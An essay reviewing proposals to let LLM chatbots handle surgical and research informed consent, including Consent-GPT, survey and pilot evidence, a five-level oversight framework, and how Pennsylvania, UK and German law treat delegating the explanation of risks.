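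The hybrid doesn't require a check after the participant talks to the LLM, though. The researcher's compulsory meeting comes before that conversation, so it can't correct any misunderstanding that arises later, and participants have to opt in to a follow-up. The LLM is also meant to flag signs of confusion in its report. That could work well for someone who types "I don't understand", but much less well for someone who thanks the LLM without realising they have misunderstood. Auditing a random sample of transcripts would help the ethics board judge the system, but most would go unread. A surgeon who reviews transcripts, by contrast, could read each one before operating. A short compulsory check after the LLM conversation would be simpler, and well worth the staff time for a risky drug trial.

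### How far this applies to treatment

Research consent is in some ways an easier case for a chatbot than clinical consent. Most countries require an ethics board to approve the materials, so someone outside the research team already reviews the script. Goldschmitt and colleagues left research out of their review of digital consent because they expected the circumstances to differ. They reasoned that patients often face immediate risks and urgent decisions, and that hospitals have to fit consent into a working day, while a study may have staff and money set aside for it. They also assumed that the personal risk in research is typically minimal, which is fair for a study that needs a saliva sample but not for the first trial of a new cancer drug.

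The information patients need also differs. In the rare disease study, the only alternative to taking part was declining, so the same quiz answer was correct for everyone. A surgical patient has to compare several options, and the best one depends on their health and what they care about. Someone who regrets agreeing to a genetic test can still choose not to post the saliva kit, but Robin can't reconsider once the anaesthetic has started.

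Robin's hospital could script a chat for gallbladder surgery, with an optional message about the breathing tube and hoarseness. But Robin would have little reason to open that message without already knowing that abdominal surgery can affect the voice.

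## The proposal to delegate surgical consent to AI

Some ethicists think an AI system could take over much of the conversation before surgery, not just before a genetic test. Allen and colleagues published the best-known proposal in 2023. Their hypothetical system, Consent-GPT, would use an LLM, unlike Gia.

Allen and colleagues give the example of Jane, a mother of three who wants permanent contraception. She discusses the options with her doctor and decides on tubal ligation, an operation that closes the fallopian tubes so that eggs can't reach the womb. Normally, a junior doctor would then explain the procedure and its risks and ask her to sign. Instead, Jane gets a link to an app and can ask it questions at home in the weeks before surgery. If the app can't deal with a concern, it refers her to the surgeon, who may arrange to see her before the operation. When she has finished, the app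 sends a transcript to Jane and the surgeon and adds it to her medical record. On the day of the operation, the surgeon confirms the information and her consent. Allen and colleagues expect this last conversation to be brief, because the app will have handled most of the consent process.

The proposal covers only competent adults who are acting voluntarily. This assumes clinicians already know that a patient is acting voluntarily, but they find this out partly through the consent conversation.

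### The comparison with junior doctors

The argument doesn't require the AI to be as good as a careful surgeon. It goes roughly like this:

1. Surgeons already delegate procedural consent to junior doctors, and professional guidance permits this if the delegate is competent.
2. Junior doctors often lack the time, training or knowledge to do it well.
3. An LLM could give fuller and more consistent information, without time pressure, and leave a complete record.
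4. The main worries about LLMs, such as errors and unclear responsibility, also apply to junior doctors or to other medical technology, so they aren't reasons to reject LLMs outright.
5. Where a surgeon may delegate consent to a junior doctor, delegating it to an LLM would therefore probably be better.
6. If research shows that LLMs are better, doctors may have a duty to use them in preference to junior doctors.

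Allen and colleagues write that they have not explicitly argued in favour of Consent-GPT. They also accept that the argument fails at the first step wherever the law doesn't let surgeons delegate consent even to a colleague.

The second step is well supported, but the third had little evidence in 2023. Allen and colleagues cited the faster consent among families who used Gia, which they later called an "LLM-supported approach" in a survey paper. But Gia follows a script, and those families had chosen it themselves for a research study. The trials in Singapore and Shanghai are more relevant, but both involved more human checking than Consent-GPT would.

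The fifth step also compares only part of what a junior doctor does. A delegate has to explain the operation, but also notice when something is wrong and call the surgeon. Allen and colleagues wouldn't require the app to formally assess capacity, voluntariness or understanding, since junior doctors rarely do. But even a junior doctor who only asks "Are you happy to go ahead?" can see the patient's face and who else is in the room. An LLM could be better at explaining and worse at noticing problems, so a study showing that it explains better wouldn't settle which delegate is preferable.

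This is a particular problem for the sixth step. A duty to choose the LLM over the junior doctor makes sense only if the hospital has to choose between them. It could give patients the app and then ten minutes with a trained junior doctor, who would no longer need to spend that time reciting risks. This would cost more than the app alone, but would probably be better than either one alone.

### What Jane told the app

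Allen and colleagues published excerpts from a simulated conversation between Jane and Consent-GPT. In one message, Jane says she is no longer sure she wants the operation, because it seems invasive and risky. She adds, "But I don't want to upset my partner."

The app's reply is kind and mostly sensible. It assures Jane that the decision is hers, mentions less permanent contraception, and suggests that she talk to her partner and perhaps to a healthcare provider or counsellor. However, it doesn't ask what would happen if her partner were upset. Talking to her partner is good advice if Jane is just nervous and considerate, but if her partner is pushing her to have the operation, it sends her back to the person pressuring her. The reply also leaves Jane to contact the surgeon herself.

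Jane then asks the app to keep the operation off her medical records. The app correctly refuses and explains the rules on confidentiality. Her request could be an ordinary wish for privacy, but together with the remark about her partner, it might mean she is afraid of somebody finding out. The app deals with each message separately and doesn't ask about either possibility.

A surgeon who read this a week before the operation would have good reason to ring Jane and, after checking that she could talk alone, ask what was making her hesitate, whose idea the operation was, and what she would choose if her partner didn't mind either way. Jane might explain that she had been nervous that evening and was now sure. Or she might prefer a contraceptive coil, or want her partner to consider a vasectomy. Sterilisation is rarely urgent and Jane can use other contraception in the meantime, so postponing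 it would do her much less harm than an irreversible operation she didn't want. If she seemed afraid of her partner, the surgeon could bring in staff trained to help with domestic abuse.

A brief confirmation on the day could miss all of this. The surgeon asks whether Jane has used the app and is happy to go ahead. Jane, already in a gown with her partner beside the bed, says yes. She would also say yes if she had resolved her doubts, so the surgeon can't tell from her answer that she still has them. She may assume that the surgeon has read her message and wasn't concerned by it.

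The surgeon would also find gaps in the information. The app's first explanation lists unintended pregnancy as a risk if the operation fails, but omits that such a pregnancy is more likely than usual to be ectopic, which means it grows outside the womb and can be life-threatening. Jane later complains that the app didn't warn her about pain, and the first explanation doesn't mention pain after the operation. Today's models would probably do better than this 2023 demonstration, but a surgeon still can't confirm the information a patient has received without knowing what it was.

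The transcript is an advantage of the proposal, but it helps Jane only if somebody reads it. She may have typed something that she would never have told a junior doctor, whose short note might have left it out anyway. In a 2025 paper, Allen and colleagues suggest that more patients might refuse treatment after talking to an LLM, because they would feel less social pressure to agree.

### Flagging doubts for the surgeon

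Under the 2025 paper's proposal, the LLM's report to the doctor would also include warnings about any explicit or implied sign that the patient lacks understanding or capacity or isn't acting freely. These warnings would make the transcript easier to use, so the final conversation could do more than the brief confirmation in Jane's case.

Jane's message is explicit enough that an LLM would probably flag it. But under the framework, the LLM writes its report after the conversation, which may last for weeks, and a surgeon should hear about a doubt like Jane's straight away. The framework also states only that the physician "can" review the report. A hospital that adopted the scheme would need to make this review compulsory.

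Some pressure wouldn't show in the text, for example if Jane's partner told her what to type. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that text-based LLMs can't detect visible signs of distress. They suggest clear routes to a human clinician and, later, systems that interpret facial expressions and body language. The transcript could also cause trouble, because the app sends Jane a copy and her partner may have access to her phone.

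In *On the risks of depersonalizing consent and the safe implementation of LLMs*, Hildebrand (2025) considers pressure from family members one of the main risks of removing clinicians from medical decisions, and believes a conscientious, trained professional can address it. Hildebrand was responding to *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, a paper about using GPT-4 to imitate different styles of doctor-patient communication, but the point applies equally to Jane.

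### Trust, clicking through and knowing when to ask for help

Allen and colleagues anticipate that patients might not trust an algorithm with such a personal decision. They reply that delegation already separates the person who takes consent from the person who operates, and that consistent information might build trust over time. Sassi, Hahn and colleagues object in *Beyond algorithmic trust* (2024), a commentary on the paper, that this reply seriously underestimates the interpersonal side of trust.

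The objection has some force, because trusting information differs from trusting a person. Robin, the singer awaiting gallbladder surgery, might believe all the app's information about hoarseness and still want to know that the surgeon understands what losing a singing voice would mean. Talking to a junior doctor doesn't guarantee this either, but the junior doctor is on the surgical team and can pass the concern on in person.

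Making the software sound warmer might not solve the problem. Rudra, Balke and colleagues argue in *Large language models for surgical informed consent* that simulated empathy can give patients a misleading sense of emotional connection. They would limit LLMs to recognising signs of fear or uncertainty and alerting the healthcare team. Under this rule, whether the app had notified Jane's surgeon would matter much more than its sympathetic reply to her.

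Another worry is that patients will click through the app as they do with terms and conditions. Allen and colleagues suggest simpler answers, attention checks and follow-up questions. These would help, especially if patients had to explain the operation in their own words. The demonstration doesn't do this. Its explanation ends with a statement, much like the one on paper forms, that by consenting, Jane acknowledges that she understands the procedure and its risks, benefits and alternatives.

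*AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) lists the risk that doctors, too, will click through, accepting the consent an LLM has obtained without checking it thoroughly. The length of the transcripts makes this more likely. The published excerpts contain only three messages from Jane but run to about 1,000 words. If a patient asked 13 questions, the average in Shanghai, and got answers of similar length, the transcript would run to nearly 3,000 words. Reading it would take about 12 minutes, which is longer than many surgeons spend on the whole consent discussion. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether reviewing transcripts would save time compared with delegating to junior doctors.

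The hardest objection to answer is that an LLM can't assess its own abilities the way a doctor is expected to. A junior doctor who doesn't know something is supposed to recognise this and ask a senior colleague. Allen and colleagues concede the objection in their 2023 paper. They reply that the surgeon should remain responsible, that hospitals need systems for validating the consent, and that developers should share liability if faulty software harms a patient.

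This does more to settle who is to blame than to prevent the mistake. The proposal relies on the app to refer any concern it can't adequately address, which it can only do if it recognises those concerns. In Jane's case, it wrote a fluent answer and carried on. A hospital could reduce the problem with fixed rules that don't depend on the LLM's assessment of its own answer. For example, the software could alert the surgeon whenever a patient expresses doubt about having the operation, mentions another person's wishes, or asks something the approved sources don't cover. The software would still have to recognise such messages, but that is easier than judging whether it has dealt with them well.

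Allen and colleagues also want formal tests of the system's medical accuracy before patients use it. But accuracy in a test may not carry over to conversations with patients. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) cites a study in which LLMs working alone identified medical conditions correctly 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models identified them correctly in fewer than 34.5% of their responses, no better than people using other resources. A consent tool therefore needs testing with the patients who will use it.

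Mourão and Juliasse would let an LLM influence care only when three conditions are all met: there is enough evidence for the risk involved, clinicians have the time and authority to reject its output, and a named party is responsible for each foreseeable failure. They class helping with consent as a high-risk use. Under their proposal, hospitals could also spot nominal sign-off by recording how long clinicians spend on reviews and how often they overrule the software. If surgeons approved every Consent-GPT transcript within 20 seconds, the hospital would have good reason to doubt that they were reading the transcripts.

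### What 376 British adults thought

In November 2024, Allen and colleagues tested public opinion of Consent-GPT in an online survey of 376 people. Each participant read one of three versions of Robin's story, chosen at random. All three used the same consent conversation, written by GPT-4, but Robin had it with the surgeon, a junior doctor or the app, depending on the version. The conversations with doctors took place in person on the morning of surgery and lasted ten minutes, while the app was available at any time in the two weeks before surgery.

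| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 124 | 131 | 121 |
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Strongly agreed that it was valid | 86.3% | 88.5% | 62.8% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |

Validity differed to a statistically significant degree between the app and the two doctors, but not between the surgeon and the junior doctor. Participants seemed to have little objection to delegation itself.

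The gap in satisfaction is much larger. Of those who read about the app, 35.5% would have been dissatisfied with it, even though the words were the same. Some people evidently thought that Robin's consent counted but wouldn't want to consent this way themselves. Participants rated their trust in doctors as a source of medical advice at 8.4 out of 10 on average, and their trust in specialised medical AI at 4.1.

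Allen and colleagues' validity figures combine ratings of whether the consent was meaningful, whether it was sufficient for surgery, and whether the surgeon had Robin's proper permission. They don't show that the consent would stand up in court. The paper also cites research in which laypeople judged consent more by whether a person was able to decide than by how well informed the decision was. Robin appeared able to decide and signed the form, so high ratings were likely in every group.

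It's also unclear how much of the difference came from the AI. The app's conversations were online and the doctors' were face to face, so participants might have been less satisfied with a human doctor on a messaging service too. But the app allowed two weeks for questions, which should have raised satisfaction with it.

The survey can't show what a surgeon's check adds. In both the junior doctor and Consent-GPT versions, participants read that the surgeon "checked over" the signed form before the procedure. Nobody read a version in which the surgeon checked nothing, or one in which the surgeon read the whole transcript and called Robin about it. Some participants may have imagined a careful review and others a glance, so the 87.6% is support for AI consent with an unspecified check by a surgeon. A follow-up survey could vary only what the surgeon does.

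The researchers recruited the sample to represent the UK population by age, ethnicity and gender, but half the participants were 32 or younger and none was over 60. The survey therefore left out many of the people most likely to need an operation, who may feel differently about apps.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, whether Robin could justifiably sue the hospital after a complication. If the app had mentioned the complication beforehand, the median rating was 20, compared with 10 for either doctor. If nobody had mentioned it, the median was 81 for the app, 71 for the junior doctor and 75 for the surgeon. Participants thought suing was slightly more justified when the hospital used AI, but whether the patient had been warned made a far bigger difference. A hospital concerned about complaints should therefore worry mostly about omissions, which a surgeon is unlikely to catch by glancing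 at a signed form.

### Trying it out on a tonsillectomy

In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale, Mills and Costello, 2024), 86 people in Wales took part in a conversation rather than only reading one, as the survey participants had. These laypeople, nurses and surgical staff pretended to be patients awaiting a tonsillectomy and spent 15 to 20 minutes questioning GPT-4.

Afterwards, 86% of participants found the information clear and 71% felt adequately informed. Only 57% felt the AI respected their preferences, the same share would recommend the process, and only 42% felt reassured about the security of their data. Participants appreciated the detail and consistency but missed being reassured by a person. This fits the survey's finding that many people would accept AI consent without liking it.

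This is weak evidence, however. There was no comparison group, and nobody tested what the participants had understood. Some of them already worked in surgery, and none was about to have their tonsils removed. The exact percentages also deserve some caution. All ten reported results take one of only four values (86%, 71%, 57% and 42%), each within a percentage point of a multiple of one-seventh. Answers from seven people would produce this pattern, although it may be a coincidence among 86.

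### The colorectal surgeons' answer

The Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland (ACPGBI), a professional body for bowel surgeons, set up a taskforce to plan how its members should use AI. In *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, Kinross, Lam and colleagues (2025) accept that AI agents can technically hold a complete consent conversation. They also think AI could make information more consistent, overcome language barriers and even offer empathy. But they note that AI consent has no legal precedent, and conclude that surgeons' legal and ethical duties to provide informed consent "cannot be delegated to AI".

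The disagreement with Allen and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. They would delegate explaining and answering questions, but the surgeon would still have to make sure the consent was valid, as when delegating to a junior doctor. The taskforce's statement therefore rules out a surgeon blaming the app for invalid consent, but doesn't settle which parts of the conversation the app may handle or how much of the transcript the surgeon must read. Kinross and colleagues recommend more work on these implications and on best practice.

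They also consider publicly available LLMs unsafe for direct clinical care, because these models can hallucinate and are not regulated medical devices. A surgeon who followed their advice could not simply send Jane to ChatGPT. A tool built for consent would first need proper validation and regulatory approval. Models have improved since 2025, but that doesn't remove the need for approval.

The recommendations came from a survey of the association's members and a meeting of ten consultant surgeons, two surgical trainees, a nurse, four computer scientists and two lawyers. No patient is listed as attending. Only 122 members completed the survey, and the published results cover their knowledge and use of AI and their trust in it, not consent. The position on consent is best read as the considered view of a small expert group, which is still useful to surgeons who want to know what colleagues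 would find acceptable.

### Five levels of influence

Most people in these disagreements either accept or reject AI consent as a whole. In October 2026, Koliou and colleagues proposed a middle position for surgery in general, with safeguards that depend on how much the tool can influence the patient's decision.

| Level | What the tool does | What clinicians and the hospital do | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
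| 1 | Edits text that staff will use | A named clinician checks that the meaning is the same and approves it | Routine, under supervision |
| 2 | Gives patients fixed material, such as a simplified leaflet or draft translation | Staff verify the content, test it with users and offer an alternative without AI | After local approval |
| 3 | Answers questions or prompts patients to explain things back | The hospital restricts the tool's sources and logs its answers, and clinicians step in quickly when needed | Pilot with active monitoring |
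| 4 | Communicates a risk estimate for this patient | A clinician checks that the estimate applies and interprets it for the patient | Only in a governed clinical pathway |
| 5 | Ranks or recommends treatments, assesses capacity or voluntariness, or gives final authorisation | Independent clinicians oversee the tool, while the surgeon and patient make the decision | No autonomous consent |

Koliou and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary tool for bowel surgery. It starts at Level 2, showing patients a plain-language leaflet that a clinician has approved. An LLM that helped staff tidy up the leaflet beforehand would be Level 1. At either level, a clinician can correct the text before any patient sees it.

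The hospital then adds a chatbot that uses the leaflet to answer questions, which moves the tool to Level 3. The chatbot must use only its approved source and refer questions that the leaflet doesn't cover. Clinicians record important answers and corrections, and the hospital restricts or suspends the chatbot if it repeatedly gives unsupported answers.

At Level 4, the tool starts giving each patient an individual risk of complications. The number has to come from a separate prediction model that researchers have tested on suitable patients. The LLM may explain the number but must not produce one of its own. For instance, if the model estimates a 6% risk within 30 days, the tool should give the patient exactly that figure and period.

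Finally, at Level 5, the tool ranks the treatments. A ranking can hide a value judgement, such as putting a slightly longer life ahead of avoiding a stoma (an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag). Many patients would weigh these differently, so the surgeon has to examine the assumptions behind the ranking and discuss them with the patient.

A tool's level depends on the most influential thing it does in practice. A hospital can't classify a tool as Level 3 if it occasionally ranks treatments, even if it mostly answers questions. Good test results and clinician review don't lower the level.

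This is more useful than a general demand for human oversight, because hospitals can use it to decide what to add when a tool gains a new function. But a tool with less influence can sometimes do more harm. The Korean liver surgery forms suggest that even simple editing can weaken the description of risks, and a mistake about blood thinners in a leaflet is more dangerous than a clumsy chatbot answer about parking. Hospitals should therefore consider possible harm separately, and check a Level 2 leaflet on major surgery more carefully than its level alone would suggest.

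The framework is also untested. Koliou and colleagues developed it from the literature and agreed on it among themselves without a formal consensus process. They acknowledge that nobody has studied whether different people would assign the same tool to the same level, or whether the safeguards catch errors.

Consent-GPT could be difficult to classify because its level depends on how it is used. When it explains tubal ligation and answers Jane's questions, it is at Level 3. Allen and colleagues also suggest that an LLM could adjust the risks for a patient's age and other illnesses, which would move it to Level 4. If the hospital treated Jane's agreement in the app as final, Consent-GPT would be at Level 5, a use that Koliou and colleagues would not support.

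The 2025 version, which flags signs that a patient isn't acting freely, could be classed as Level 3 or Level 5. Assessing voluntariness is a Level 5 function, but Koliou and colleagues let Level 3 tools alert clinicians to safety concerns. Which level applies probably depends on what the surgeon does when the LLM finds nothing to flag. If the surgeon still asks Jane in private whether she wants the operation, the software only serves as an extra warning system. But if the surgeon takes a clean report as proof that nobody is pressuring her, the software has in effect assessed voluntariness.

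## What the law requires the treating doctor to do

Whether a surgeon may leave the explaining to an app is partly a legal question, and the answer differs between countries. Suppose Robin and the surgeon agree in clinic to remove the gallbladder, and the surgeon leaves the risks to a consent app. Robin tells the app about singing for a living. The app explains bleeding, infection and injury to the bile duct, but never mentions that the breathing tube can leave a patient hoarse. The surgeon opens the transcript, doesn't read it, and signs the form. The operation goes well, but Robin is hoarse for three months and loses a season's work. (Hospitals often leave anaesthetic risks to the anaesthetist, but assume that this surgeon had taken them on.)

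Kinross and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI consent had no legal precedent. In their survey of colorectal surgeons, 76% were concerned about liability when AI is involved in a bad outcome, and 86% saw the lack of regulatory guidance as a barrier to using AI. The best guide is therefore the existing law on assistants, junior doctors and leaflets. Pennsylvania, the UK and Germany have each developed that law differently.

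### The neurosurgeon's assistant

Megan Shinal had a non-malignant brain tumour that had grown back and threatened her eyesight and a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. In November 2007 she had a 20-minute consultation with Steven Toms, a neurosurgeon in Pennsylvania. Toms later testified that they discussed removing all or only part of the tumour, according to *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018), a journal's digest of the case. Partial removal was safer in the short term, but the tumour would probably return. Shinal told him that she wanted to be there for her child, and he took this to mean that he should remove the whole tumour if the risk seemed reasonable. She decided to have surgery that day but did not choose between full and partial removal.

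Her later conversations were with Toms's physician assistant, who is not a doctor. The assistant answered her questions by phone about scarring, radiation and the date of the surgery. At a later clinic visit, the assistant examined her and told her more about the surgery, and she signed the consent form. The form didn't cover the specific risks of total and partial removal, according to *PA Supreme Court Ruling*, an account by the law firm Post & Schell.

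During the operation, Toms perforated the carotid artery. Shinal had a stroke and lost part of her sight. She sued, testifying that she recalled hearing only about the risks of coma and death, and that she would have chosen the safer operation if she had known about it.

In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held by four votes to three that jurors deciding whether a patient gave informed consent can't count what the surgeon's assistant told her. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could count anything a qualified assistant had said, and they had found for the surgeon, Toms. He argued that the information matters, not who conveys it. The majority replied that a doctor can't be confident that a patient understands the risks and alternatives without talking to her directly. They also cited Toms's own testimony against him, in which he described consent as a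 compact between surgeon and patient and said, "I have to hear it, I have to know it."

A chatbot doesn't solve this problem, even though patients can ask it questions. The judges wanted the patient and the doctor to talk to each other, partly because of what the doctor learns from the conversation. Robin had a long exchange with the app, but the surgeon learned nothing from it.

Justice Max Baer dissented. He would have let doctors delegate the conversation while remaining liable for it, and he found no support in the law for requiring surgeons to inform patients personally, as Robeznieks reported in *Informed-consent ruling may have "far-reaching, negative impact"*. He also feared that seriously ill patients would wait longer to see a doctor.

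The court ordered a new trial and left open whether Toms had obtained valid consent. Allen and colleagues' 2023 paper on Consent-GPT incorrectly describes the ruling as a finding that Toms had failed to do so.

### Act 61 and its list of delegates

The ban on delegation lasted four years. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 61* (2021), which took effect on 30 June 2021, allows a physician to delegate the task of obtaining consent to a "qualified practitioner" and rely on the information that practitioner gave the patient, which also counts as evidence in court. The change applied even to lawsuits already under way. Stevens & Lee, another law firm, summed up the effect in the title of its note, *Back to 2017*. In 2023, Allen and colleagues still cited *Shinal* as an example of a legal system that rejects delegation, and inferred that such a system would be unlikely to accept an LLM.

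Their conclusion about LLMs still holds in Pennsylvania, but for a different reason. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's amended *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* lists the qualified practitioners: physician assistants, nurse practitioners, midwives, certain registered nurses, other physicians, and doctors in training. Each must know the patient's condition and the procedure, and must work under the physician's supervision or direction or in collaboration with the physician. Software isn't on the list, so a Pennsylvania surgeon can't delegate the task of obtaining consent to an app, however accurate it is.

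It's less clear whether an app can supply some of the information. Under the Act, consent is informed if the patient "has been given" a description of the procedure and its risks and alternatives, but the Act doesn't specify who or what must give it. Doctors have long used leaflets and videos, and a surgeon could argue that an app is no different. But the legislators told courts to count what qualified practitioners tell a patient and gave no similar instruction about other sources. A judge could conclude that *Shinal* still applies to every other go-between, so nothing Robin learned from the app counts. The cautious course is to have someone on the list go through the main risks in person.

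The physician must also obtain consent personally if the patient asks them to do so or to answer a question themselves. If Robin had typed "I'd rather ask the surgeon about this", the unread transcript would have contained a request with legal force.

It is uncertain whether Pennsylvania law required the surgeon to mention hoarseness. The Act covers the anaesthetic as well as the surgery, but it requires disclosure only of the risks and alternatives that a "reasonably prudent patient" would need to know to decide. Most prudent patients could decide without hearing about a few days of hoarseness. A court would have to decide whether to treat the hypothetical prudent patient as a singer.

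### Montgomery and the risk that matters to one patient

Robin has a stronger case on this point in the UK because of what happened to Nadine Montgomery. She had diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely. Women with diabetes have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Montgomery (Appellant) v Lanarkshire Health Board (Respondent)* (2015). Her doctor didn't warn her because most women who heard about the risk chose a caesarean, which the doctor believed was not in their interests, according to the Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with serious disabilities.

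UK doctors could previously defend their silence by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have kept silent too. The Supreme Court replaced that test. A doctor must now take reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware of any material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk that would matter only to this particular patient counts as material if the doctor knows or should know that it would. Judges decide whether the doctor met this duty, not medical experts, as the Professional Negligence Bar Association's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* emphasises. (Since *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* in 2023, professional opinion does help decide which alternative treatments are reasonable.)

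This duty concerns what the patient knows and how much care the doctor took over it. The doctor doesn't have to say every word, so a surgeon can use a leaflet, a nurse or an app. But "should know" is a serious problem for Robin's surgeon, who can hardly argue that there was no way of knowing about the singing, because Robin told the app about it and the transcript was in the medical record. The transcript would help a surgeon whose app had mentioned hoarseness, but it would help Robin's lawyer here because the app didn't mention it.

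If Robin had never mentioned singing, the argument would be about whether a careful doctor would have asked. That case would be harder to win, though the GMC expects doctors to find out what matters to each patient.

*Montgomery* also matters for how hospitals set up their apps. A hospital that wanted calmer patients could set its app to play down the risks most likely to make people cancel. It would then be treating every patient who used the app as the doctor in *Montgomery* treated her patient.

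### An app against the GMC's conditions

The GMC's guidance isn't legislation, but a doctor who seriously departs from it can lose the right to practise, even if no patient was harmed. Before delegating part of a consent conversation, the doctor should consider how complex the information is, how uncertain the outcome is, and whether the patient already trusts the doctor or the delegate. The doctor should also consider anything unusual about the patient's condition and any concerns the doctor anticipates. Gallbladder surgery is common and its results are well known, so it's generally a good candidate for delegation, but Robin's voice is a reason for caution in this case.

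The delegate must then meet four conditions, which the GMC wrote with human colleagues in mind. The first is suitable training and competence. A hospital can test an app more thoroughly than it can test a trainee, because it can put 500 questions to the app in an afternoon. But the results apply only to the version it tested, and a developer can replace the underlying model overnight, while a junior doctor's competence does not change that quickly.

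LLMs do better on knowledge of the procedure, its benefits and harms, and the alternatives. In Beijing, the LLM's consent texts covered alternatives far better than the doctors' own. But 10% of the Berlin chatbot's answers contained a hallucination when it had the hospital's document. Both findings come from particular models and procedures, so the hospital would need figures for its own app and for gallbladder surgery.

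The delegate also needs the skill to hold the kind of dialogue the GMC describes. Allen and colleagues suggest in their 2025 survey paper that consent software could have built-in questions to find out which risks each patient would care about. "Do you use your voice for work?" would be easy to add, but it wouldn't have been enough for Robin, because the app already had the answer and didn't link it to the breathing tube.

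Agreeing to refer back is the hardest condition for software to meet. The GMC also wants the delegate to feel competent, and an app doesn't feel competent or agree to anything. On a more generous reading, the app would only have to refer difficult questions to a clinician. Some apps might do that, but the Berlin chatbot wouldn't have qualified, because it sometimes answered questions that its document didn't cover.

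The GMC's guidance also refers to "the person you delegate to", and its standards apply to doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates. The GMC can discipline a junior doctor who pretends to know more than they do in a consent conversation, but it can't discipline an app. On a plain reading, then, an app can't be a delegate in the UK either. It makes more sense to treat the app as information material that the surgeon has chosen to use, like a more elaborate leaflet.

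The surgeon's remaining duties are much the same on either view. A doctor who delegates must still make sure that the patient has the necessary information, has had time and support to consider it, and has given consent. The doctor should also check that the patient has a realistic expectation of the outcome. Under the General Medical Council's *Delegation and referral*, doctors are accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions they give and the steps they take to keep the patient safe. Signing the form met none of these duties, but Robin's surgeon could have met most of them by reading the transcript and spending five minutes with Robin.

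### Germany's spoken explanation

German law is stricter about who must inform the patient. Section 630e of the Civil Code requires the person providing the treatment to explain everything essential to the patient's decision. This normally includes what the procedure involves, its expected consequences and risks, how necessary and urgent it is, and its chances of success. The doctor must also mention alternatives if several established methods are equally suitable but differ substantially in their burdens, risks or chances of a cure.

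Under German law, the treating person or somebody with the training needed to carry out the procedure must give the explanation orally, in terms the patient can understand and early enough for the patient to think it over. A trainee surgeon can give it, even without enough practice to operate alone, but a ward nurse can't give it for gallbladder surgery. The doctor may refer to written material that the patient has received, but only as a supplement. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, confirmed that the conversation itself must include the information the patient needs to decide. Written material can repeat or illustrate that information.

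A chatbot that types its answers therefore can't provide the main explanation, because its answers aren't oral and it isn't a trained person. Giving it a voice would fix only the first problem. The patient could still use it before or after talking to the doctor, and its answers could probably count as supplementary written material if the patient received a copy.

The Berlin hip replacement study fits these rules well, because ChatGPT only answered questions left over from the doctor's spoken explanation. The Singapore arrangement would be harder to copy, because a German anaesthetist would have to go through the essential risks again after the patient had used PEAR, so the chatbot would probably save less time. But the conversation doesn't always have to be face to face. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice accepted a telephone call for a straightforward case, so a doctor could ring Robin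 at home after Robin had used the app.

Patients may expressly waive the explanation, but a ticked box in an app's terms of use would be poor evidence that Robin meant to waive it. Robin's surgeon left the app to explain all the risks, so under German law the consent would be invalid even if the app had explained the risk of hoarseness perfectly.

### From a broken duty to compensation

A surgeon can break the duty to inform without owing anyone compensation. If Robin had woken up with a perfect voice, the surgeon would have been just as careless, but Robin would have had little or nothing to claim for. A patient who is harmed usually also has to show that the harm is connected to the missing information.

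| | Pennsylvania | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may explain | A physician or a listed practitioner | The treating doctor or a competent delegate | The treating doctor or someone trained to do the procedure, orally |
| Can the app be the delegate? | No | Not on the GMC's wording | No |
| Was hoarseness a required topic? | Uncertain | Probably, because Robin sings | Probably |
| The main question about compensation | Would the information have been a substantial factor in Robin's decision? | Would Robin have decided differently if warned? | Can the surgeon prove a proper explanation, or that Robin would have agreed anyway? |

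The Pennsylvania test makes it hard for Robin to win just because an app did the explaining. If the complication had been bleeding, which the app covered, Robin would have to prove that receiving the information properly would have been a substantial factor in the decision, despite having read the same facts on a phone and gone ahead. The missing warning about hoarseness is a better basis for a claim, if a court accepts that the surgeon had to give it.

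Few singers would refuse a necessary operation because of a small risk of hoarseness, but Robin might well have postponed it until after the season. English courts can award compensation to a patient who would only have postponed. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found for a patient whose surgeon hadn't warned her of a small risk of her back operation. She would have put it off if she had been warned, though she might have agreed to it later. In Pennsylvania, the information must bear on the decision "whether to undergo" the procedure, and a defence lawyer would surely argue that this doesn't include when to undergo it.

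Robin would have the easiest time in Germany, where the surgeon has to prove that a proper explanation took place, which is impossible in this case. The surgeon could still argue that Robin would have consented anyway. Robin could answer by giving a plausible account of a real dilemma about whether to consent, without having to prove that the answer would have been no. As a singer with a season of bookings, Robin could do that fairly easily.

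### Hospitals and developers

The surgeon's employer may have to pay instead of the surgeon. Montgomery brought her claim against the health board that employed her doctor. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the state's Supreme Court held in *Valles v. Albert Einstein Medical Center* (2002) that a hospital isn't automatically liable when a doctor fails to obtain informed consent. Post & Schell quote the court's reasoning that a hospital has no control over what a doctor and patient say to each other.

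That reasoning does not apply well to an app. Robin's hospital may have bought the app, chosen the documents it draws on, written its instructions and sent every patient the link. If so, the hospital would control most of the conversation. A Pennsylvania court might still apply *Valles*, because Act 61 left the duty with physicians, but the hospital's argument would be much weaker than it was in 2002.

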